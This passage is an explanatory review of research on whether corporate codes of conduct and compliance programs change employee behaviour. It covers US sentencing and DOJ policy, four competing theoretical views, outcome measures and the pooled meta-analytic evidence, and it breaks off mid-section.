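# Do Corporate Codes of Conduct and Compliance Programs Change Behavior? The Evidence

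## What corporate codes and compliance programs are, and how their effects are measured

A corporate code of conduct is a document that sets out how a company's managers and employees should behave, including what gifts they may accept, what to do about a conflict of interest, and how to treat customers and each other. A compliance program is the code together with the training, reporting channels, ethics officers, audits, internal controls and discipline meant to make it effective. Most large companies have both. Misconduct means acts by company members that break the law, the code or widely accepted moral norms. Researchers disagree about whether codes and programs reduce misconduct, and about what causes the decline when misconduct falls.

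### Codes and programs

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) defines a code as a separate, formal document that a company draws up for itself. The document sets out, on several issues, how at least the company's managers and employees should act toward one another, the company, outside stakeholders or society. The definition excludes single-issue policies, such as one on private internet use, and codes for one department, a profession or an industry. It also excludes unwritten norms, however firmly employees hold them. If such norms counted, "code" would mean much the same as the company's culture, and researchers could not ask whether the document changes that culture.

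A code can be a page of values or a long book of rules. Companies also call it a code of ethics, business principles or a credo. Edgar Heermance published a textbook on codes in 1924, but they became nearly universal among large companies only recently. In a 2004 count, Kaptein found codes at 52.5% of the world's 200 largest companies. *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics* (Babri, Davidson and Helin, 2019) cites a later figure of 95% for both the 100 largest American companies and the 100 largest worldwide.

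The rest of the program is easiest to picture in one company. Take an imaginary maker of hospital scanners that sells to state hospitals abroad and worries mainly about bribery. Its program might look like this:

- **Code:** a rule that no employee may give a public official anything worth more than $50.
- **Training:** a yearly session in which sales staff work through the case of a hospital director who asks for a "consulting fee".
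- **Reporting channel:** a telephone line on which employees can report a suspicion without giving their names.
- **Ethics officer:** an executive who answers questions about the code and reports to the board every quarter.
- **Internal control:** a payment system that releases no money to a foreign sales agent until two managers have approved the contract.
- **Audit:** a team that pulls fifty agents' invoices a year and checks that the agents did the work.
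- **Discipline:** dismissal for the salesman who pays a bribe, and a lost bonus for the manager who ignored the signs.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which federal judges consult when they sentence a convicted company, contains the closest thing to an official American list. It includes the same items and adds some duties. The company must periodically assess which crimes its business makes likely, make reasonable efforts to keep people with a known record of illegal activity out of positions of authority, and repair the program after an offense. It must also train its board as well as its staff.

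### Why companies have them

Under US federal law, a company is generally criminally liable for crimes its employees commit on the job and at least partly for its benefit. This holds even if they disobeyed express instructions, as the law professor Stucke explains in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (2014). A code is therefore no defense by itself, but over half a century American lawmakers and officials have given companies other reasons to have one.

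The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials for business, and it required companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate books and a system of internal accounting controls. The agencies that enforce the Act treat a compliance program as a possible reason for leniency. In a 2012 guide that Stucke quotes, they said they might decline to bring charges because of an effective program, even if it had not prevented the bribery under investigation.

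In 1991, the Sentencing Commission adopted a formula for deciding how leniently to fine a company. The judge starts with a base fine, the largest of three amounts: the amount a table lists for the offense level, the company's gain from the crime, or the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points and rises if, for instance, senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation. The score falls by 3 points if the company had an effective compliance program at the time of the offense, and it also falls for self-reporting and cooperation. The final score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

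Suppose the base fine is $10 million and nothing else changes the score. At 5 points, the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the fine is between $10 million and $20 million. The program credit lowers the score to 2 and the multipliers to 0.4 and 0.8, so the fine is between $4 million and $8 million. The company loses the credit if it unreasonably delayed reporting the offense. It also usually loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it, unless the program caught the offense early and several other conditions hold.

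Judges have almost never granted this reduction. In *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) counted 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and only 11 received it. Most of the others had no compliance program (89.6%), and 70.4% of offenders had fewer than 50 employees. The count excludes companies that prosecutors chose not to charge, and avoiding charges matters more to a large company than the reduction does. The guidelines also served as a template for compliance programs. Grilli and colleagues, who work for the Commission, regard the wide acceptance of its criteria as the guidelines' main achievement. Stucke cites figures showing that one association of ethics and compliance officers grew from 19 members in 1992 to more than 1,200 in 2012.

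After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, along with any waivers of it, and requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. Stucke cites a survey of 185 companies in which this assessment cost an average of $1.7 million in 2007. Congress also told the Sentencing Commission to review its guidelines, and in 2004 the Commission added a requirement that companies promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct. The New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ require every listed company to have a code covering directors, officers and employees.

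Prosecutors assess a compliance program earlier, when they decide whether to charge the company. They mainly use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which expands on three questions from the department's manual: whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors consider the program both as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands when they decide on charges, so a company can still benefit from improving it after the offense.

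In March 2026 the US Department of Justice issued its first enforcement policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Companies that voluntarily disclose misconduct, cooperate and put things right will escape prosecution unless there are certain aggravating circumstances, as the law firm Manatt explains in *DOJ's First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, writes in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* that putting things right includes having an effective compliance program.

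The newest addition, dated December 3, 2026, concerns companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to examine whether such a company's records allow a reliable account of what its people and AI systems did. The memo supplements the 2024 document and creates no new legal duties. As before, prosecutors may credit a program "even if it fails to prevent misconduct", according to a passage quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

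A company therefore gains from having a program whether or not the program works. The clearest example is the fine reduction, which only convicted companies can receive, so every company that has received it had a program that failed at least once. The policy has a sensible rationale, since no program stops every offense and companies would have less reason to build one if they lost all credit after the first failure. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division long took the opposite view. Stucke reported in 2014 that the division gave programs no weight in fines and almost none in charging decisions, because it saw the true benefit of a program as the crime it prevents. The division has since adopted the Justice Department's three questions for its own cases.

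Officials ask about practice to try to distinguish real programs from those that exist only on paper. But they must judge after the fact, and companies can produce training logs and hotline procedures more easily than proof that a program prevented crimes. Babri and colleagues list further motives for adopting a code, including protecting the company's reputation and imitating other companies. The existence of a code is therefore weak evidence that the managers who adopted it expected it to change behavior.

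### Five ways to measure the outcome

Changes in behavior are hard to measure because people hide misconduct. Studies of codes use five kinds of outcome, some much closer to actual conduct than others. Padding an expense claim can illustrate all five.

*Ethical judgment* is what a person thinks of an act. For example, a researcher might describe a salesman who claims for a $60 dinner he never ate, and ask employees to rate how wrong this is on a scale from 1 to 7. *Stated intention* is what people expect they would do in the salesman's place. Researchers usually collect both with vignettes, which are short invented dilemmas put to everyone in the same words. In a Norwegian study that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, Marnburg (2000) gave the same dilemmas to employees of companies with and without codes. The weakness of both measures is that someone can think padding an expense claim is wrong,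 expect to resist it, and still do it in a month when money is short.

Questions about *self-reported behavior* ask employees about real acts, such as how often in the past year they claimed money they had not spent. The people with the most to report have the most reason to lie, even in an anonymous survey. Asking about *behavior observed in others* partly avoids this problem, because employees risk less by reporting that a colleague padded a claim. But the answers still depend on what employees are in a position to see, and five people may report the same incident. Adams and colleagues (2001) used a question of this general type when they asked 766 working Americans, 465 of them at companies with a code, how ethically people behaved at their workplace.

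*Official violations* are cases on record, such as claims that auditors confirmed were false, fines from a regulator or convictions in court. Their great advantage is that somebody investigated them, but they leave out violations that nobody caught.

Laboratory experiments don't quite fit this scheme, because the researcher watches people choose. Hegarty and Sims (1979), for example, recorded whether 165 business students chose to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Kaptein and Schwartz found only five such studies when they reviewed the field, while 61% of the studies asked respondents for their perceptions of practice. Researchers also disagreed about what a code was for. Some looked at fraud, others at child labor or corporate reputation, and one asked companies whether their code had affected profits. Two researchers can therefore both call codes "effective" and mean quite different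 things.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the statistical results come in one of two forms. The first is the *correlation*, written r, which measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose a researcher surveys 100 employees at companies that punish violations strictly and 100 at lax ones. If 40 employees at the strict companies and 60 at the lax ones have seen misconduct in the past year, the correlation between strictness and seeing misconduct is −0.2. The minus sign means that employees at the strict companies were less likely to have seen misconduct, but it does not show that strictness caused the difference.

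The *standardized difference*, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If employees who took a course rate the wrongness of padding expenses at 5.5 on average, those who did not rate it at 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the trained employees would score above the untrained average. A d can be converted into an r and back, and for groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. For d, the benchmarks are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

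Either number is an estimate from a sample, and a *confidence interval* shows how far off it may be. Researchers usually compute a 95% interval, using a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the invented survey of 200 employees, the interval around −0.2 runs from roughly −0.33 to −0.06. With 2,000 employees, it would shrink to between −0.24 and −0.16. An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no relation. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into an average effect, usually has a narrower interval than any single study, but pooling does not remove a flaw that the studies share.

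The *share of variance explained* is r multiplied by itself. It is the part of the differences between people in one variable that a researcher could account for by knowing the other. For an r of −0.2, it is 0.04, or 4%. Even a share this small can reflect a sizable difference between groups. In the invented survey, which has this r, 60 in 100 employees at the lax companies had seen misconduct, compared with 40 in 100 at the strict ones.

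## Four views of what codes and programs do

A company that punishes violations strictly may have little misconduct because its employees fear dismissal, have honest bosses, or can meet their sales targets without cheating. Some companies look strict but don't enforce the rules they publish. Researchers have built four views of codes and compliance programs around these possibilities. Few researchers hold any of the four in pure form, but the views lead to different predictions and advice.

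### Codes and programs work

Laws that reward compliance programs are based on the assumption that the programs reduce misconduct. In *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World*, Baer (2025) describes compliance as a network of people and organizations that watch for wrongdoing and report it. She credits compliance with curbing misconduct and helping information flow more freely.

The imaginary scanner maker illustrates the benefit of information. A hospital director asks its salesman for a "consulting fee". The salesman may not realize that this would be a bribe, but he can learn this from the code and the yearly training. They also make it easier for him to refuse, since he can blame company rules. If he agrees to pay anyway, a colleague who sees the contract can call the reporting line and alert someone with the power to stop the payment.

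A program also reduces what people can expect to gain from a violation. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, bases this argument on rational choice theory, which the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. On this theory, people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from their lawful alternatives. In simplified form, the expected gain is G − pL, where G is the benefit of the offense, p is the chance of detection, and L is what the offender loses if caught.

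Suppose a bribe would earn a salesman a $20,000 commission and dismissal would cost him $150,000. If the company catches one bribe in twenty, his expected loss is $7,500, so he can expect to gain $12,500 overall. If audits and a second manager's approval raise the chance of catching him to one in five, his expected loss is $30,000 and the bribe no longer pays.

Few people make such calculations, so criminologists have loosened the theory. Schell-Busey describes a version for corporate crime that Paternoster and Simpson proposed in 1993. It adds informal penalties, such as the disapproval of friends and family, and the gains and losses the employee expects for the company. It also allows for people who rule out an act because they think it is wrong. A code that managers uphold can therefore deter an employee who has little fear of prosecution, because he expects to lose his colleagues' respect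 as well as his job if he breaks it.

Employees also learn norms at work. The criminologist Edwin Sutherland argued in the 1940s that people learn crime from those around them, as they learn anything else, and that they learn the excuses along with the techniques. One of his cases, which Schell-Busey retells, was a young car salesman with high ideals who quit two jobs over dishonest practices. In his third job, he decided that the business was rotten but that he had to go along with it. His colleagues called crooked deals "shrewdness", and after some years he would have denied that he was dishonest.

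Ronald Akers, another criminologist, added rewards and punishments to this account. His example was price fixing among 29 leading American electrical companies, which came to light in 1960. Superiors and coworkers taught new employees how to fix prices and how to justify it, and the employees learned that it led to promotion. Supporters of codes expect the same process to teach compliance. The code states the norm, managers follow it where new employees can see them, and the company promotes people who keep to it and punishes those who don't. In time, on this view, employees come to see bribery as wrong as well as risky.

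Under both theories, a code works only if the company doesn't reward people for breaking it. If a company pays large bonuses for sales and ignores how employees make those sales, employees can earn more by cheating and new employees learn to cheat, even if the code forbids it. Schell-Busey accepts this and leaves open which of the two mechanisms matters more. Supporters of compliance programs see this condition as a reason to back the code with training, audits and discipline.

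### Codes and programs are window dressing

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that the law gives companies a reason to build programs that do not meet this condition. Her argument has four steps:

1. In many areas, including criminal sentencing, securities law and employment discrimination, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it had an "effective" program.
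2. Courts and regulators have trouble judging whether a program is effective, especially after an offense.
3. A company can easily copy the outward signs of an effective program, such as a code, a hotline and an ethics officer, without reducing misconduct.
4. Some companies have reason to do this. Breaking the law can be profitable when penalties are low or detection is rare, and managers may collect the benefits while bearing few of the losses.

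If she is right, the legal credit weakens deterrence because it lowers the penalty a company expects without changing its conduct. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown* likewise argues that compliance programs have become "myopically focused" on limiting criminal investigations and prosecutions of companies.

Even a large company with committed leaders will have some violations, so it too must buy the standard features to avoid harsh treatment for them. Krawiec thinks this benefits the people who sell and run programs. Lawmakers leave "effective" vague, and company lawyers, consultants and compliance staff fill in the details to their own and their employers' advantage. Some industry insiders called the 1991 sentencing guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". Early drafts had contained no credit for programs, and business groups lobbied hard for it.

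Krawiec knew of only two cases between 1994 and 2001 in which judges had granted the fine reduction, but she argued that the guidelines still motivated companies. She cited a 2000 survey in which 53% of ethics officers said the guidelines had "a lot of influence" on their organization's commitment to ethics. The survey is good evidence that the guidelines led companies to adopt programs, but it doesn't show that the programs were hollow. Krawiec based that claim on the studies available in 2003, which in her reading found no link between the recommended programs and less misconduct. She also conceded that most managers probably want to prevent violations and may use their programs to do so.

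Management researchers use the term *decoupling* when a company keeps a formal program for outsiders to see while its daily work runs by other rules. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran's *Corporate ethics practices in the mid-1990's* (1999) found that the vast majority of the Fortune 1000 companies it studied had adopted the inexpensive and possibly symbolic parts of ethics management, such as codes and policies, but that they differed substantially in their efforts to put them into practice. The same researchers found a likely reason in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999). Outside pressure tended to produce features that a company could easily separate from its daily work, while top managers committed to ethics tended to build it into that work.

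Decoupling may also help misconduct spread. In *The Dangers of Decoupling*, MacLean and Behnam (2010) used a single case to build a theory of how deceptive selling became widespread at a large financial services firm in the American life insurance business. The firm had decoupled its compliance program from its core business. The program gave the firm what MacLean and Behnam call a "legitimacy facade", and behind it deception became institutionalized, or an ordinary part of the job. The firm eventually lost its legitimacy with outsiders too.

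An agent at such a firm might sell life insurance as if it were a savings plan. The firm has a rule against misleading customers and a department that checks the paperwork. A regulator sees the department and investigates other firms instead. The agent sees that the department never asks what he tells customers, and that the colleagues with the most misleading pitches win the sales prizes. He keeps selling the same way, and the program has made the regulator less likely to catch him.

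A single case can show that this process is possible, but not how common it is or whether the firm would have had less deception without a program. *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, by MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, provides some wider evidence from a study of 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where companies had decoupled their ethics programs, employees were more likely to see the program as illegitimate and to feel that the company had broken its promises to them. They were also more cynical, and unethical behavior was more common. Employees may therefore recognize that a program is for show even when it satisfies regulators.

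A company can have a hollow program without acting in bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews. Practice departed from policy in different ways and for different reasons, even among companies under identical pressure. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

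### Culture and leaders do the work

Linda Treviño, who wrote several of these studies with Gary Weaver, instead points to culture to explain why some programs work and others don't. "Ethical cultures are more important than are codes and programs," she says in the Ethical Systems interview *Featured Collaborator of the Month*. Muel Kaptein, co-author of the 2008 review of codes, also emphasizes culture.

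Suppose the scanner maker hires a new salesman, who reads the code once but watches his boss every day. He sees what she does when a large order depends on a "consulting fee", whom she promotes, and how she treats the colleague who objects. This shows him which rules the company is serious about. He takes the code seriously if her behavior fits it, and otherwise follows her example. Treviño therefore advises companies that discover misconduct not to assume that firing one or two "bad apples" will solve the problem, but also to find out what in their culture supports the behavior, including what it rewards.

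For *Managing ethics and legal compliance* (1999), Treviño and colleagues surveyed employees at six large American companies and found that an approach based on shared values worked best. It depended on leaders' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of employees, rewards for ethical conduct, concern for outside stakeholders, and consistency between policies and actions. The most harmful factors included a culture of unquestioning obedience and employees' belief that the program existed only to protect top management from blame.

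In *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, Weaver and Treviño (1999) looked more closely at one large financial services company, asking employees how much its program aimed to affirm ethical values and how much it aimed at compliance, meaning obedience to rules under threat of punishment. Perceived emphasis on values was associated with seven outcomes, and perceived emphasis on compliance with four. The number of outcomes doesn't measure the size of each effect. Both studies rely on employees' perceptions, and employees who like their company may rate its program and its conduct more favorably.

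Managers tend to agree with Treviño. In a 1999 survey by Jose and Thibodeaux, which Schell-Busey cites, 98.8% of marketing and human resource managers thought top management support affected ethical behavior, 93.0% thought corporate culture did, and 70.9% thought codes did. These are opinions about what works, but they fit the usual form of this view, in which codes are useful but secondary.

The law professor Todd Haugh's *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017) goes further and argues that programs can do harm. Haugh points out that people who commit corporate crimes usually think of themselves as good people, so before they act they need a rationalization that reconciles the crime with this self-image. Programs modeled on criminal law make rationalizing easier because they bring into the company many of the features that make people see the criminal law as illegitimate. For example,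 a salesman who has seen the company punish a colleague over a $55 lunch may tell himself that the rules are a game, and then treat a real bribe as a technicality. If Haugh is right, more rules and penalties could increase misconduct, contrary to the simple deterrence calculation. Haugh's case rests on the psychology of offenders, and showing how often this happens would require comparing programs.

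Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that companies aim too low when they build programs to satisfy enforcement authorities. She sees two faults in these "enforcement-driven" programs. The first is that they cover areas where authorities have been active, such as bribery, money laundering, antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity, but a company's main risks may lie elsewhere. The scanner maker might guard carefully against bribes but have no good way for an engineer to report that a scanner gives patients too much radiation.

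The other fault is the standard they set. Authorities accept that no program can prevent every violation, and companies adopt the same standard and tolerate some misconduct. Martinez cites behavioral ethics research suggesting that tolerating small violations can lead to larger ones. She wants companies to start instead from their purpose, the risks of pursuing it, and their own ethical standards.

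Part of her evidence is that many large companies offend repeatedly despite heavy spending on compliance. Some parent companies have had up to 225 compliance cases with penalties of at least $1 million. In 2012, HSBC paid $1.256 billion under an agreement to avoid prosecution over money laundering. A year after the agreement expired, the bank agreed to pay more than $100 million to resolve fraud charges. But a very large company has more people who can break the law, so its program may have prevented some offenses even if the company was penalized repeatedly.

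Martinez agrees with Krawiec that legal pressure shapes programs, but her argument mainly supports the view that culture matters most. She wants companies to keep their programs and run them by their own values. *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) gives some support to this distinction between outside pressure and inner commitment. It found that outside factors had more influence on a program's scope, while management's commitment had more influence on how the program tried to control behavior.

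### Pay, targets and opportunity decide

Critics of goal setting argue that the targets a company sets and rewards can push employees to break its code, even though everyone involved may have read it and agree with it. Suppose the scanner maker tells a salesman to sell ten machines by December or lose his job. By late November he has sold eight. He can't find two more honest buyers in time, but he can bribe a hospital director or backdate an order from January. His manager, whose own bonus depends on the same ten machines, doesn't ask how he made the sales.

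Opportunity matters as well as motive. Schell-Busey notes that white-collar offenders are at the scene of the crime every day and commit it with the skills they need for their jobs. A company can't keep its salesmen away from customers, so it has to rely on controls over contracts and payments, which managers under pressure may be tempted to bypass.

Carrier Management's *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees to Deceive* (2017) describes a study, led by a University of Kansas business professor, of a unit whose middle managers coerced employees into deceiving upper management about the unit's performance. Upper management cared so much about the unit hitting its performance numbers that the numbers displaced the goals they stood for. Many of the employees raised ethical concerns, but most went along, even if only to keep their jobs. More ethics training would probably have done little for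 employees who already saw the problem. The case also complicates the idea that misconduct spreads by example from the top, since upper management passed down the pressure to meet the numbers but was itself the target of the deception.

Financial pressure may have a similar effect on whole companies. Krawiec cites a 2002 study by McKendall and colleagues in which less profitable companies violated workplace safety rules more often. Their managers may have spent less on safety to save money, but struggling companies may also have older and more dangerous equipment.

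In 1983, after examining the contents of many corporate codes, Cressey and Moore concluded that codes "have done very little to relieve the organizational pressures to be unethical". Benson replied in 1989 that this conclusion was premature, because companies had spent the 1980s adopting and improving codes.

A rational choice theorist can accept most of this, because the theory already counts a bonus among the benefits of misconduct. If the commission on the bribed sale rises from $20,000 to $40,000, the bribe is profitable again even with a one-in-five chance of detection. Rational choice theorists and those who put pay first disagree about whether companies can and will make detection and punishment strong enough to offset the targets they set. The pay and culture views also overlap, since Treviño calls performance management systems "crucial" and counts reward systems among the things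 that make a culture good or bad. Their predictions differ most clearly when an honest, well-liked leader keeps an impossible target. Someone who puts culture first would expect many employees to miss the target honestly, while someone who puts pay first would expect them to cheat.

### What each view predicts

Executives are a hard case for all four views, because they oversee the program that is supposed to restrain them. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, an overview for companies and teachers, lists as an open question whether compliance is mostly for "the little people". It also notes that prosecutions tend to come years after an offense. By then the responsible managers may have left, and shareholders bear the cost.

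The predictions in the table follow from the mechanisms above, though supporters of each view have not always stated them.

| Question | Programs work | Window dressing | Culture and leaders | Pay and targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a code alone matter? | A little, by informing employees | Only for the company's image and liability | Little, because employees watch their leaders | No, if cheating pays |
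| Does training matter? | Yes | No, though it gives the company records to show | Only if daily practice matches it | Little, because employees often know the rule |
| Does a change of leader matter? | Only if enforcement or norms change | Only if the new leader ties the program to daily work | Yes, a great deal | Only if targets or pay change |
| Do targets override rules? | Not if detection and penalties are strong enough | Yes, because the program is separate from the business | Only where leaders allow it | Yes |
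| Do codes bind executives? | Yes, if the board enforces them | No, the program mainly protects them | Only executives who already hold themselves to the rules | Only if breaking the code doesn't pay |

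## Whether having a written code goes with less misconduct

Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed the field in 2008 and counted 79 studies of whether codes work. They classed 35% as finding codes effective and 16% as finding a weak link. Another 33% found no significant link, 14% had mixed results, and one study found that codes did harm. About half of the studies are favorable if those with a weak link are included, but only about a third are clearly favorable. These percentages are poor evidence of whether codes work, because a study's result also depends on how many people the researchers asked and what they asked about.

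### Why counting verdicts is a poor method

Suppose codes improve behavior slightly (d = 0.2), and every study compares 50 employees at companies with a code to 50 at companies without one. Chance differences between such small groups are large, so only about 17% of the studies would find a significant effect. With 400 employees in each group, about 81% would. A reviewer who simply counted significant results would conclude from the small studies that codes usually fail and from the large ones that they usually work, even though the effect is the same in both. Collecting more small studies would not help, since most of them would also miss the effect.

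Reviewers also have to reduce a study with many results to one verdict. Murphy and colleagues (1992) asked about 18 kinds of behavior. Having a code was associated with better conduct on 13 of them, but significantly so on only two. Weaver and Ferrell (1977) asked 133 marketing managers how often they did each of 17 unethical things, such as padding an expense account. Those at companies with codes reported doing 14 of them less often, and five of the differences were significant. Reviewers might classify these results as either weak support or mixed.

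A review's conclusion can also depend on which studies it includes. Schell-Busey examined two earlier reviews that both concluded that codes help but had no study in common. Ford and Richardson (1994) relied on nine studies, five of which supported codes. Loe, Ferrell and Mansfield (2000) cited 17, but only four of those had tested statistically whether codes affect decisions or behavior, and those four were evenly split.

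### What pooling the results adds

Schell-Busey's meta-analysis estimates how large the effect of a code is. She found 173 studies of codes, but most could not be used to estimate this. For example, 44 only analyzed what codes contain, and 21 only surveyed how common they were. Her final sample had 36 studies, none published after 2003, with a total of 63 effect sizes. Of these, 39 compared people with and without a code, and the rest concerned enforcement, rewards for unethical behavior, and support from top management.

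Schell-Busey converted each comparison into a d and weighted it by 1 divided by its variance, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. A study comparing two groups of 50 people has a variance of about 0.04 and a weight of 25. A study comparing two groups of 400 has a variance of about 0.005 and a weight of 200. But codes, companies and questions also differ from study to study, so she added an estimate of this variation to every study's variance. If the extra variance is 0.035, the weights become about 13 and 25, and the large study counts for less than twice as much as the small one.

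The table gives her averages for the presence of a code. Positive numbers mean people with a code gave more ethical answers or behaved more ethically.

| Outcome | Average d | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 0.19 | just above 0 to 0.37 | 11 |
| Individual intentions | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 5 |
| Individual behavior | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Company judgments | 0.15 | includes zero | 3 |
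| Company intentions | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 | 2 |
| Company behavior | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 10 |

Five of the six averages are statistically significant, but most are small. If behavior follows a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that about 58% of employees with a code behave better than the average employee without one, compared with 50% if codes made no difference.

All ten results on "company behavior" come from questionnaires that asked employees about their companies. One of the ten, Somers (2001), surveyed 613 management accountants and found that those at companies without codes knew of significantly more fraudulent financial reporting. Without this survey, the average falls from 0.17 to 0.13, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.26.

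At the other extreme, Singleton and colleagues (2003) studied 492 cooperatives, such as credit unions and rural electric utilities, and found more fraud at those with a formal ethics policy, and also at those with ethics training and monitoring. Schell-Busey suggests that these policies may have been just for show. A cooperative may also write a policy because it has just had a fraud, or find more fraud because it has started looking for it.

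Companies with codes may also differ from other companies in ways that affect conduct. A large company is more likely to have a code, and it may also have more auditors and more to lose from a scandal. About half of the 36 studies used control variables to adjust for at least some of these differences. For company behavior, the four results with controls average 0.11, with an interval that includes zero, while the six without controls average 0.23. A gap this large could easily arise by chance among ten results. Still, the average should be lower with controls if part of the apparent effect comes from the kind of company that adopts a code.

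Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets the code, but only three of the eight results on individual behavior came from laboratory or similar experiments. Those three average 0.11, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.32, which includes both zero and 0.20, the average for all eight results. The experiments are therefore too few to confirm or contradict the surveys.

Ethical judgments show the reverse pattern. The three results from studies that assigned codes at random average 0.49, while the other eight average 0.08. Schell-Busey takes this as evidence that a code can change what people think is right, rather than that ethical people choose to work at companies with codes. Her argument needs some caution because the randomized results probably include DeConinck's (2003) survey of 200 sales managers, which she flagged as an outlier. Without it, the overall average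 for judgments falls from 0.19 to 0.12. Even if she is right, people who judge misconduct more harshly may not behave any differently.

The average for individual intentions also depends heavily on which results are included. Three American results average 0.48, while one from the Netherlands and one from Turkey average −0.03. Schell-Busey suggests that American companies, which adopted codes earlier, may have learned to write and use them better. With only five results, almost any other difference between the studies could also explain the gap.

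Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, which would inflate Schell-Busey's averages. She calculated that it would take eight unseen studies with an effect of exactly zero to bring her average for individual behavior down to 0.10, and seven to do the same for company behavior. She thought a thorough search was unlikely to have missed that many. This margin gives some protection against missing studies, but not much. At least two published studies that found no effect of codes on official violations are missing from her averages for codes.

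### Violations on record

Mathews (1987) looked at administrative and civil violations at several hundred corporations over eight years. (Schell-Busey gives the number as 337 in one passage and 485 in another.) Having a code did not affect whether a company had violations, or how many it had, in any of the statistical models Mathews tried.

McKendall and colleagues (2002) examined violations of the Occupational Safety and Health Act at 108 manufacturers. They sorted the violations into serious, willful, repeat and other, and having a code of ethics was unrelated to all four. This is a demanding test, because codes usually concentrate on matters such as conflicts of interest, gifts, bribery, inside information and theft. A code could reduce bribery without reducing safety violations.

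Schnatterly (2003) found a result more favorable to codes. She matched 57 firms that had committed economic crimes, according to articles in *The Wall Street Journal*, with 57 that had no such record. Codes did not predict which firms had committed a crime, but firms with codes had committed significantly fewer crimes. One possible explanation is that codes help companies stop misconduct sooner, but a single study of 114 firms can't establish this.

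These studies use official records rather than employees' opinions of their company, but those records omit undetected violations. If a code prevented a few offenses per hundred companies, the effect might be too small to detect in data like these.

### Existence and enforcement

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, is a broader meta-analysis of unethical choice at work, which combines intentions and behavior. The "apples" are individuals, the "cases" are the moral issues they face, and the "barrels" are their organizations. The paper treats codes as a feature of the organization and distinguishes between having a code and enforcing it.

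Across 19 samples totaling 10,414 people, having a code had a correlation of about −0.04 with unethical choice, and the interval around this figure included zero. A single random sample of that size would have given an interval of roughly −0.06 to −0.02. The actual interval was probably wider because results differed across the samples. Enforcement, by contrast, had a strong negative correlation with unethical choice.

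In summary, the two meta-analyses seem to contradict each other. Schell-Busey reports a significant effect of codes and concludes that they deserve their central place in policy, while Kish-Gephart and colleagues found no reliable link between a code's existence and conduct. Their numbers are closer than this suggests. For groups of equal size, the conversion is

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

so Schell-Busey's d of 0.20 for individual behavior becomes an r of 0.10. Her 0.17 for company behavior becomes 0.09. She counted ethical conduct as positive and the later paper counted unethical choice as positive, so the comparison is between −0.10 or −0.09 and −0.04.

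Suppose a researcher surveys 100 employees at companies with a code and 100 at companies without one. With an r of −0.10, 45 of the first group and 55 of the second might have committed some violation in the past year. With an r of −0.04, the numbers might be 48 and 52. Both differences are small, and the uncertainty in Schell-Busey's estimates covers most of the gap between the two correlations. Converted to r, her interval for company behavior runs from about −0.15 to −0.02, which includes −0.04. Her interval for individual behavior narrowly excludes it.

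The gap may be even narrower because codes are widespread. The 4 in the formula is correct only if half of the employees work under a code. If 90% do, it becomes about 11, and the same d of 0.20 gives an r of only 0.06. A code can therefore make the same difference to each employee but correlate less with conduct when few employees lack one. The effect on the pooled figures depends on the share of people with a code in each study. In the survey by Adams and colleagues, about 61% of respondents had one, so the correction is tiny.

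On either estimate, a company that only publishes a code should expect little change. Even a small improvement could be worth the modest cost of writing a code, but only if the code caused it, and most of these studies can't show that.

### Why codes can appear to do harm

When Kish-Gephart and colleagues held enforcement and the organization's ethical climate constant, having a code became associated with slightly more unethical choice. This could look like support for Krawiec's or Haugh's view that programs can backfire.

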